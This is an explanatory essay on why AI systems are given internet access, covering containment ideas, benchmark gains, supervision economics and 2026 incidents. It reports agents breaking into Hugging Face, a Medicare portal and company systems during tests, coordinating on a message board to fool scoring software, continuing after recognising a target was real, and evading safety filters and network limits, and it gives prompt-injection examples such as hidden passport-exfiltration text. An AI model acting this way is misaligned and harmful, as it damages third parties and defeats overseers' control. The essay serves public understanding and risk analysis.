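# Why companies and governments compete to deploy AI systems with internet access

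## What does it mean to connect an AI system to the internet?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has internet access if it can read from or act on outside networks. This access ranges from looking up search results to working unattended inside a person's own accounts. Researchers who worried about very capable AI once discussed keeping it off networks altogether. The leading companies instead build systems that browse, run code and fill in forms online, and many of their leaders say that competition makes it hard to be more careful. Assessing that claim requires both game theory and evidence of what companies and governments have done.

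An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a developer sets by training the model on text and other data. It takes in text and produces text. Suppose a traveller wants three nights in Lisbon in May for under £400. Without an internet connection, the model can draft a plan using information from its training data, such as which districts suit a first visit, which airlines used to fly the route and roughly what a room cost. It can't look up current fares, and the traveller still has to do the booking. With a connection and a browser, the same model can search for flights, open the airline's site, enter the passenger's name, pay with a stored card and put the confirmation in a calendar. A mistake in drafting the plan only produces a bad paragraph, but a mistake in booking may leave the traveller with a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week,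 which the airline and the bank also have to deal with.

The second system is an AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a command line, to reach a goal. The model still only produces text, but the software around it treats text in a certain format as a command. The software runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model can then produce another command, until the task ends. This software therefore provides the internet connection, and whoever configures it decides what the model is supposed to be able to reach.

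Developers often run a model's commands in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model's actions away from outside systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it uses isolated virtual computers in the cloud. A sandbox can still have internet access, and OpenAI disabled it only for some tasks. Even in those tasks, models could reach an internal service for installing software packages, which was itself connected to the internet.

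### Degrees of access

The narrowest kind of access is search over a stored index. An organisation that uses ChatGPT can have it search pages that OpenAI has already collected instead of the live web. New pages, pages behind a login and pages that change with the visitor may be missing, according to OpenAI's help page *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee how fresh a particular copy is. For the Lisbon trip, ChatGPT could find museum descriptions but not dependable fares. The setting suits customers with strict rules on data, because fewer queries go to an outside search provider. OpenAI warns that stored pages can still contain malicious instructions. This leaves a risk of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in a web page, email or file to make an AI agent follow the outsider's instructions.

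Live read-only browsing lets an AI system read the current version of a web page. WebGPT, an OpenAI research system, is a clear example because its developers published the full list of its commands. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find text in a page, quote it, scroll, go back and stop. The software ignored anything else. Such a system could find tonight's fare but could not buy the ticket, because it had no command for filling in a form.

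Giving code outbound network access is a bigger step than it may look, because a program can send data as easily as fetch it and doesn't need a browser to do either. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has its internet access off by default when it works in the cloud, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. A customer can turn it on for a particular environment, restrict it to a list of approved sites, and allow only three types of request, which normally just retrieve information. *Agent internet access* also describes an attack in which a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the bug report includes a command that appears to reproduce the error. When Codex runs the command, it sends the message from the latest code change to the attacker's server. For ordinary web searches, Codex uses a stored index by default, which reduces its exposure to malicious instructions like these.

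To book the whole trip, an agent needs a browser logged in to the user's accounts. It then acts with the traveller's authority, and the airline's server receives much the same request as if the traveller had clicked. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), an early paper on general-purpose web agents, listed personal profiles, payments and application forms among the sensitive matters such an agent could handle. The researchers noticed that agents could generate harmful actions on live websites, so they checked every action by hand before it ran. That is sensible in a laboratory, but a commercial agent that needed a person to approve each click would save its user little time.

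That creates a pull towards agents that run unattended for hours. This last degree of access is more about supervision than reach, and it can be combined with any of the kinds above. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. Many safeguards for AI assistants check one action at a time, and OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence had a result its staff would not have approved. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, but the newer one often kept trying. An unattended AI travel agent could watch fares for a week and rebook after a cancellation, but it could also rebook four times before anyone checked.

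### Four points of access, and who decides at each

A company can connect a model to the internet during training, evaluation or internal deployment, or when it releases the model to the public. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside the company or for customers.

A model may use the web during training if the tasks it is learning involve the web. In reinforcement learning, software scores the model's attempts at a task and strengthens the behaviour that scored well, so a developer that wants a good web researcher has a reason to let the model practise on real pages. WebGPT had live access during and after training. Developers can also withdraw this access. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of the day, would no longer reach the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported for Engadget in *OpenAI says it's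 cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an "offline world" instead. *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*, an article in the French trade publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur, describes this as a large store of indexed and cached web content. The article adds that Anthropic, the rival developer of the Claude models, considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully offline. If Anthropic is right, training offline makes models somewhat less capable, in addition to taking engineering time.

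Evaluation means testing what a model can do, including the damage it can cause, so a developer may remove safeguards that customers would meet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards in July 2026. The developer also decides whether a model has internet access during evaluation. In October 2026, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

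In internal deployment, a company's own staff use a model for their work, sometimes well before release. OpenAI gave limited internal access to a long-running model, paused that access after unwanted behaviour, then restored it with new monitoring. It made all three decisions itself and published an account afterwards.

Public release is the stage that outsiders can see and the first at which they have some say. The developer picks the date and the default settings. Customers then choose among the available settings: an administrator may limit staff to stored pages, while a programmer elsewhere gives Codex access to the whole internet. Governments have less say than one might expect. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, then an unreleased model, because of its hacking abilities, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI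 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Legal duties exist, but they take effect late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act, applies its risk procedures to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It extends them to internal use only in some cases, to address the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

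A company can connect a model to the internet long before the public sees it, and it can connect models that the public will never see. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the company paused frontier-model research runs that could execute code or use online tools, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could safely resume. None of these runs depended on a product launch, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI had left internet access off in many of that model's training environments, but agents got online through flaws in the package service. Websites are exposed to a new model from the time it can first reach the internet, which may be months before the company announces it.

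### The early expectation of containment

Early writing on the subject assumed that an AI would start out disconnected and asked whether it could be kept that way. In a dialogue on a 2002 web page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, one person proposes keeping a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are sure it is safe. The other replies that an AI smarter than any human would talk them into releasing it: "Humans are not secure."

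Yudkowsky tested this without such an AI by playing the part himself. A volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they typed to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper didn't let the AI out, Yudkowsky owed him $10 in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July. The rules he wrote afterwards excluded real-world bribes and verbal tricks, and barred both sides from revealing anything but the outcome. An unsigned web page, *AI-Box Experiment*, reports that he won both games, then won one of three later games for higher stakes and lost the other two. Five games with secret transcripts are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal". At most they suggest that some people who were sure they wouldn't let the AI out were persuaded to do so.

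In his rules, Yudkowsky gave an "input-only" internet connection that can send arbitrary GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page, as an example of something a real AI could obviously use to escape. The web address in a GET request can carry a message out, even though the request's formal purpose is to bring a page in. OpenAI allows GET and two other request types even when a Codex customer chooses the tighter setting.

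The best-known discussion of containment is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Its ninth chapter divides the ways to control an AI far more able than people into those that shape its goals and those that limit what it can do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) lists the limiting methods: "boxing" the system physically or informationally, making it depend on rewards that humans control, running it on inferior hardware or data, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. A discussion of Bostrom's book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes physical boxing as taking away robotic arms and perhaps adding a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves, in case the AI learned to transmit by shuffling electrons inside its own processors.

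A milder design was the Oracle AI, which would answer questions and take no actions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how dangerous even an oracle would be and whether boxing would help. The unconnected trip planner also answers questions without taking actions, but it is far less capable than the oracle these writers imagined. All these authors were writing about superintelligence, so their arguments do not obviously count against giving a browser to a weak model.

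### WebGPT and the burden of proof

In December 2021, the WebGPT team at OpenAI gave a weak model a browser and explained why they thought this was acceptable. Their paper is an early statement of the trade-off by a developer that had itself connected a model to the internet. Nakano and colleagues started from GPT-3, which answered from its training alone, and taught it to look things up and cite what it found. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task, and in 69% they preferred them to the top-voted answers on a Reddit question forum. Live access also kept the answers up to date.

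To illustrate the risk, the team imagined a model that could fill in forms and might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human had demonstrated this, a model that happened to do it once and scored well would probably learn through reinforcement learning to do it more often. The team still judged the risk from WebGPT's side-effects on the world to be very low, because the browser could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and the model seemed far too weak to use those abilities to gain greater ones.

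They did not expect the second reason to last. They wrote that the "burden of proof of safety" for giving models web access, "even at train time", should increase as models become more capable. They also suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

The argument holds up for WebGPT's own effects on the world, but it is less useful for judging how outside content could affect the model. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to AI agents, points out that WebGPT took in web content without cleaning it and had no defence against goal hijacking, in which hostile text redirects an agent from its user's task. Limiting the browser to reading does not prevent this, because the model takes in the hostile text by reading it. A second gap matters more for what came later. The WebGPT team did not say who should judge whether a developer had met the burden of proof. Their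 discussion of live access also did not consider what a developer should do if meeting that burden took a year and a rival went ahead in the meantime.

### Who takes part, and what a race is

Several groups have a stake in how that burden is met. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models and make most decisions about access. Cloud and chip firms rent or sell them computing power, and earn more when agents run longer. Investors fund development well before the profits they hope for. Business customers buy the agents and choose settings, usually knowing little about what happened before release. Governments regulate developers, buy from them, and compare themselves with other governments. Some companies have more than one role. Google, for example, both trains models and rents out computing power.

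A race is a contest in which the reward depends on being ahead of rivals, so time spent on safety can put a competitor behind. Ordinary competition doesn't have to work this way. Suppose two companies have built agents that can book the Lisbon trip, and each could spend three more months testing what its agent does with a stored credit card. If travellers will switch to a better agent once it appears, the company that keeps testing loses three months of sales and little else. But it may lose the whole market if travellers stay with whichever agent comes first. Governments may be competing for military or economic advantage instead of customers, but they can also fall behind while they test.

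## What do developers and their customers gain from the connection?

The more an internet connection is worth, the more a company gives up by testing for three more months. The most obvious gain is current information. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and the model's knowledge stops in May, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Its knowledge was therefore about two months out of date at release, and without a connection it would fall further behind.

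A connected model can also check its answers online. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual accuracy, Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points worse than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to get right, and on about half of those it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. A search could replace many of these guesses, but only if the model runs one. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, and a model that does this may also fail to search when it is unsure.

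Customers probably care more about finished tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's flagship model of September 2026, advertises that Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. OpenAI estimates that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 72.6% and Sol scored 65.7%. But OpenAI used the part of the test that works without internet access, so the results show that Astra is good at operating a computer and only suggest how it would handle an airline's website.

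### The same model with and without tools

The cleanest way to measure the gain is to give one model the same questions with and without a connection. Developers come close to this with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, designed to be hard even for specialists and to resist a quick internet search. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on it, the model scored 56.3% when it could only reason and 64.7% when it could also search the web, open pages, and write and run code. Each run had a limit of a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and another Claude model marked the answers.

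The table below adds scores that R&D World (2026) collected from developers' documents and a pair of scores that LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* took from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
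| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |

The developers reported all these figures themselves, and DeepSeek did not detail which tools it allowed, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Even so, Opus 5 without tools scored lower than the older Opus 4.8 with them. LLM Reference dates the Opus 4.8 score to 28 May 2026, eight weeks before Opus 5 came out. On this exam, removing the tools lowered Anthropic's score by more than those eight weeks of progress had raised it. DeepSeek's model trailed Opus 4.8 by seven points when neither had tools and led by two when both did. If that comparison is even roughly fair, a developer with a weaker model has a particular reason to connect it.

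These gains can't all be attributed to the web, because the tools also let the model run code and Anthropic's two runs don't separate the two effects. The software around a model can also change its score, even without internet access. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it reuse its earlier work.

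Some of the gain might also come from cheating. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam and articles about it, so a model with a browser may find the answer key. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had a second model read every transcript, and marked leaked answers as wrong. For the earlier Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) improved its detection, found three more instances of cheating, and cut the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. A correction that small wouldn't explain an eight-point gain, but it covers only the cheating Anthropic caught.

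BrowseComp, by contrast, tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web, so a developer that withheld access would have almost nothing to report. Access gives a developer little advantage over others that also grant it. OpenAI lists Astra at 91.5%, Opus 5 at 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. More computing power still helps a bit. Anthropic reached 93.6% by having ten copies of Opus 5 work together, at a higher cost.

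Such differences affect where models place in public rankings. In a June 2026 listing by AI Stats, the top seven scores on Humanity's Last Exam were all labeled "with tools". Anthropic's Opus 5 would have tied for first place in that list with tools and come seventh without them. The eighth entry, Opus 4.6, had no label, although Anthropic had also obtained that score with tools. A buyer who skims such a list can't tell whether a model ranks higher because it is better or because it was better connected. The official leaderboard, run by the data company Scale AI, focuses on models without tools, and Zoom gave this as one reason for starting its own.

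Not every ranking rewards internet access so directly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a widely used composite index that includes several tests in which a model has to work as an agent. An agent can run commands in a sandbox without using the internet, so these tests may reward tool use without rewarding internet access. A poor score also does not necessarily stop a release. On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI published the model's score of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, nearly eight points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

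### Practice, realistic tests and the default position

Developers can gain from the connection before they have any customers. A model trained on the live web encounters the same conditions its users will, such as pages that change overnight and forms that reject a date. A stored copy of an airline's site can show a fare, but it can't respond to a booking unless someone builds a simulation that does. OpenAI accepted this handicap when it moved frontier training offline. The size of the handicap is a guess until someone compares two copies of one model, one trained online and the other offline, on the same live tasks.

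Realistic use also reveals rare faults. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately. Such attempts appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a separate goal. A trial of a few hundred simulated tasks would probably have missed them. So a developer can argue that some internet access makes its product safer, as long as the monitoring works and the model doesn't harm outside systems in the meantime.

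The last gain for developers is becoming the default choice. People tend to keep the browser and assistant they start with, so the company that supplies them gets the next task without competing for it. Once an agent has a traveller's passport number, card and seat preferences, switching to another means providing them all again. OpenAI included Astra in existing ChatGPT subscriptions, so subscribers got a new agent without buying anything else.

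It is uncertain how long such a lead lasts. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder observed that no model could establish a clear lead over the others, which supports the view that AI models will become interchangeable. If they do, the default matters more for ordinary users, who would have less reason to switch. It may matter less for a business that rents several companies' models through one cloud provider, because changing supplier can take little work.

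### Why customers stop approving each step

The customer has to decide how closely to supervise the agent. Suppose a travel office uses an agent to make 20 bookings a day, each booking takes 30 actions, and a clerk needs 20 seconds to read and approve each action. The approvals take 200 minutes a day. If the clerk instead spends two minutes checking each finished booking, checking takes 40 minutes a day, and the agent can keep working while the clerk is away.

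An approval pays for itself if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *c* the chance that the clerk notices, *L* the loss to the office if the action goes ahead, and *k* the cost of the clerk's time. At £30 an hour, 20 seconds cost about 17p. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the clerk catches half of those, approval is worthwhile only if a harmful action costs the office more than about £330 on average.

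The numbers are invented, but the formula helps to explain why customers switch approvals off. Better models lower *p*. Long runs of harmless requests lower *c*, because a clerk who has approved 900 actions in a row tends to stop reading the requests. *L* includes only the office's own losses. If the agent's mistake hurts the airline or another passenger, that loss is an externality, meaning it falls on people who took no part in the decision, and it gives the office no reason to keep requiring the clerk's approval.

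On large jobs, a customer may be unable to approve every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) cites a tester who migrated 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, work that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. The anecdote comes from the company selling the model, and the customer is unnamed. Still, nobody could have read every change in that time, so a customer who insisted on doing so would have lost most of the time saved.

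A sensible compromise is for the system to ask for approval only where *L* is large, for example before a payment. OpenAI describes Astra as working roughly this way. In Codex, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on "sensible assumptions" where appropriate and waits only on consequential decisions. This approach depends on the model recognising which decisions are consequential.

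OpenAI also offers Auto-review, which can block an agent's action without waiting for a person. On tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour, Auto-review cut the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the rates are a poor guide to everyday work, but they give customers a reasonable basis for no longer approving each action themselves. However, OpenAI warns that Astra's extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review an action before the task continues. When software calls Astra directly, the task stops. A customer whose overnight job is interrupted may wonder whether a rival's agent would have finished it.

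Fear of falling behind gives companies another reason to deploy agents. If a competing travel office uses unattended agents to cut its booking fee by £5, the cautious office stands to lose customers as well as the clerk's time. Its manager may know that the competitor has agents without knowing whether they save money. Waiting then looks riskier than deploying them, because a wasted software budget is easier to recover from than a lost market.

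### Do the gains match the haste?

*The state of AI in 2026*, an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling meant that they had moved beyond trials in at least one part of the business. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

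Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as the year before. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of those earnings and called its effect significant, also roughly unchanged. Yet 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* offers a possible reason, citing an April study in which the consultancy Accenture found that companies were changing their processes more slowly than they were adding AI. If a clerk finishes an hour early but the office still waits two days for a manager's signature, the time saved doesn't raise profits.

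Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* gives McKinsey's sample as 1,719 people in 97 countries. It also cites a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. In that survey, 69% of firms used AI and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. Much of that period came before agents as capable as Astra, so the figure is better evidence about AI in general than about current products.

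McKinsey's earnings question has a similar limit, because it covers every use of AI, including chatbots, and not only agents. A firm that reported some effect last year would be counted the same way this year even if the effect had doubled. The flat 6% makes a large hidden improvement less likely but doesn't rule it out. All of these answers are opinions from people inside the firms and aren't backed by audited accounts.

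The surveys show that firms are spending ahead of results they can identify. About one respondent in five told McKinsey that running costs had limited their use of AI, yet 60% expected their organisation to invest more in the coming year, according to Diario TI. Either fear of falling behind or ordinary patience could explain this pattern, since new technology often costs money before it earns any, and the survey data don't distinguish between the two. Expectations seem to run high. In last year's survey, the share who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who now report that it did.

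### Doing without the connection

A firm can also refuse. OpenAI launched Astra with access off by default for enterprises, so an administrator has to turn it on. A hospital or a law firm has good reason to hesitate, since an agent that reads outside pages is open to prompt injection and one that can write to them can send out confidential records. McKinsey's adoption figure doesn't show how many firms block agents for such reasons, because the 60% of respondents at large organisations who didn't report scaling them may include people whose firms ban agents, are only running small trials or aren't interested.

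How much a firm loses by blocking internet access depends on the work. Opus 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools. On 49 recent research problems in mathematics, tools raised its score only from 90.8% to 91.3%. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program's code from the finished program and its documentation, without internet access. On the tasks that Anthropic considered reliable, Opus 5 passed 93% of the hidden tests by its fifth session. A firm could run the same sort of work in a sandbox with no outside network. Much office work also needs no connection, because the contract to summarise or the letter to translate is already on the firm's own machines. A model can answer some questions about the wider world from a stored index.

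The travel office doesn't have that option, because fares change by the hour and bookings have to reach the airline. If a developer withheld access, customers like this one would be the first affected.

### What a developer would lose by holding back

If one frontier developer kept its models offline while its rivals stayed connected, it would immediately lose some capabilities and products, however competition played out. Test scores give a fair idea of the lost capabilities. Its models would score between 5 and 17 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, lose nearly their entire score on BrowseComp, and lose very little in mathematics or self-contained programming. The developer also could not sell an agent that books flights or updates a customer database over the internet.

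Everything beyond it depends on assumptions about customers. One is that they choose between developers based on such scores, or on the tasks behind them. Another is that customers who leave won't come back when the safer product arrives, so a developer that loses three months of sales would lose the market. This is plausible for consumers because of default positions, but less so for businesses because models are interchangeable. Most of the firms in McKinsey's survey also couldn't point to any earnings they would lose by waiting.

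The best evidence would come from a developer that removed internet access from a popular product and then published how many customers left and how many returned. OpenAI's move offline in October 2026 won't provide this evidence because it covered models in training, not the agents that customers use.

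## What harm have connected systems done, and who bore it?

Developers and their customers collect most of the gains from connecting AI systems to the internet, but in 2026 much of the harm fell on organisations that had neither bought these systems nor agreed to their use. An outsider can hijack an agent through prompt injection, or the agent can exceed its instructions on its own. Police can try to find whoever hijacked an agent, but when an agent oversteps by itself, the only party to hold responsible is the company that ran it.

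### Hijacked agents

Prompt injection works because the developer's rules, the traveller's request and the hotel's web page all reach the model as text in the same input, and the model has to infer which parts are instructions to follow. Developers train models to disregard commands in web content, and they add filters and approval steps around the model. Training makes the model less likely to obey such commands, but it doesn't rule this out the way a bank's software rules out a withdrawal from an empty account.

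A hotel's web page could contain instructions, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to send the guest's passport number to a "verification" address. An agent that has the passport number and can submit forms might send it. The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do, so requiring confirmation before sensitive actions helps even when the model follows the planted instructions.

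Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instructions. A low rate can still mean a lot of harm. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who plants the line on a popular page only has to do it once, because each agent's visit is a new attempt, and 10,000 visits would yield about 100 passport numbers. The rate depends on which safeguards the testers left on and whether the attacker could adapt to them.

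The traveller bears most of this loss, so customers have some reason to demand safer agents and developers have some reason to supply them. Both have much less reason when the agent harms a stranger.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an intrusion that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company didn't yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

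The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an account at another, unnamed organisation to store stolen credentials. Hugging Face's own customers suffered little damage. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the customer content the agents accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently related to tests like the one they were taking.

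The main outside account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it could redact non-public information, and the researchers had only six days on its premises.

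Many of these agents had tasks that they couldn't solve. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Fifteen state attorneys general later wrote that the agents broke in to steal an answer key, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

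The message board also blurs the line between the two kinds of harm. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, and OpenAI counts the messages among the causes. No outsider wrote the messages, but they were still text from an untrusted source that turned agents away from their assigned tasks, much as prompt injection does.

### Anthropic's three incidents

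OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a firm that supplies such tests.

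In four of the runs, the invented company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude then used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. A third model, which Anthropic used internally for research, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

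Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, partly because the models had false information about where they were. That distinction is fair when deciding how to train the next model, but it makes no difference to the company whose database was open.

### The Medicare portal and the wikis

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent had the less dangerous assignment of researching public spending on medicine. It found a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got in anyway. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor",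 according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The notification did more to anger the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The intrusion took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, took the portal offline on 15 September and informed the prime minister's office on the 19th. The public heard a few days later. OpenAI was therefore responsible for most of the delay, but the government added about two weeks. The agency's security chief also planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything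 without the government's consent.

Other agents left traces on sites that had no security team. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts, under more than 3,700 names, on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. Fortune (2026) reported close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where agents had left links to help each other with their tasks. Agents also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left somebody's access key for a crime database in a public log.

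There is less evidence about Google. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian-language site bzh.life, mentions an earlier report that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, which can't be right as stated because Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April.

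| Date in 2026 | Developer | Why the system had access, or was near it | Who bore the harm | Days until public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Security tests with a connection left open by mistake | Three organisations, and others whose systems ran the package | 91–120 for the earliest |
| May | Google | Security test | Three companies | Unclear |
| May–July | OpenAI | Unclear; agents were exchanging help with tasks | A teacher's chemistry wiki | At least 101, by the press |
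| 19 June | OpenAI | Internal test involving online research | Services Australia | About 97, by the government |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Security test with access to an internal package service | Hugging Face and users of other services | 10 |

The table counts days from the first known intrusion or edit and leaves out many smaller cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

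### Why testing caused more trouble than products

Where the cause is known, these cases arose in training or testing, not in a product that a customer was using. This might surprise someone familiar with cars or medicines, where testing is the careful stage. AI developers remove some safeguards for security tests, and they run so many tests that even a fault that occurs once in 23,500 runs will probably appear.

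The safeguards in the products seem to help. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. The software and instructions that accompany the model in ChatGPT could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI describes its similar experiments with Codex as preliminary. If the figures are roughly right, paying customers got a much safer system than the outsiders who were exposed to the same technology during testing.

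OpenAI and Anthropic found most of these incidents by searching the records of their own training and test runs. Records from customers' agents stay with the customer or fall under rules that protect the customer's privacy, and nobody has announced a search of those records on the same scale. The lack of cases from released products may therefore reflect better safeguards, less searching, or both.

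### What the developer paid and what others paid

The economist Alex Tabarrok has called the costs that a lab's test imposes on third parties "a classic externality", according to an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq. After an attack by agents for which OpenAI had switched off its own safety filters, Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. When it gave records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

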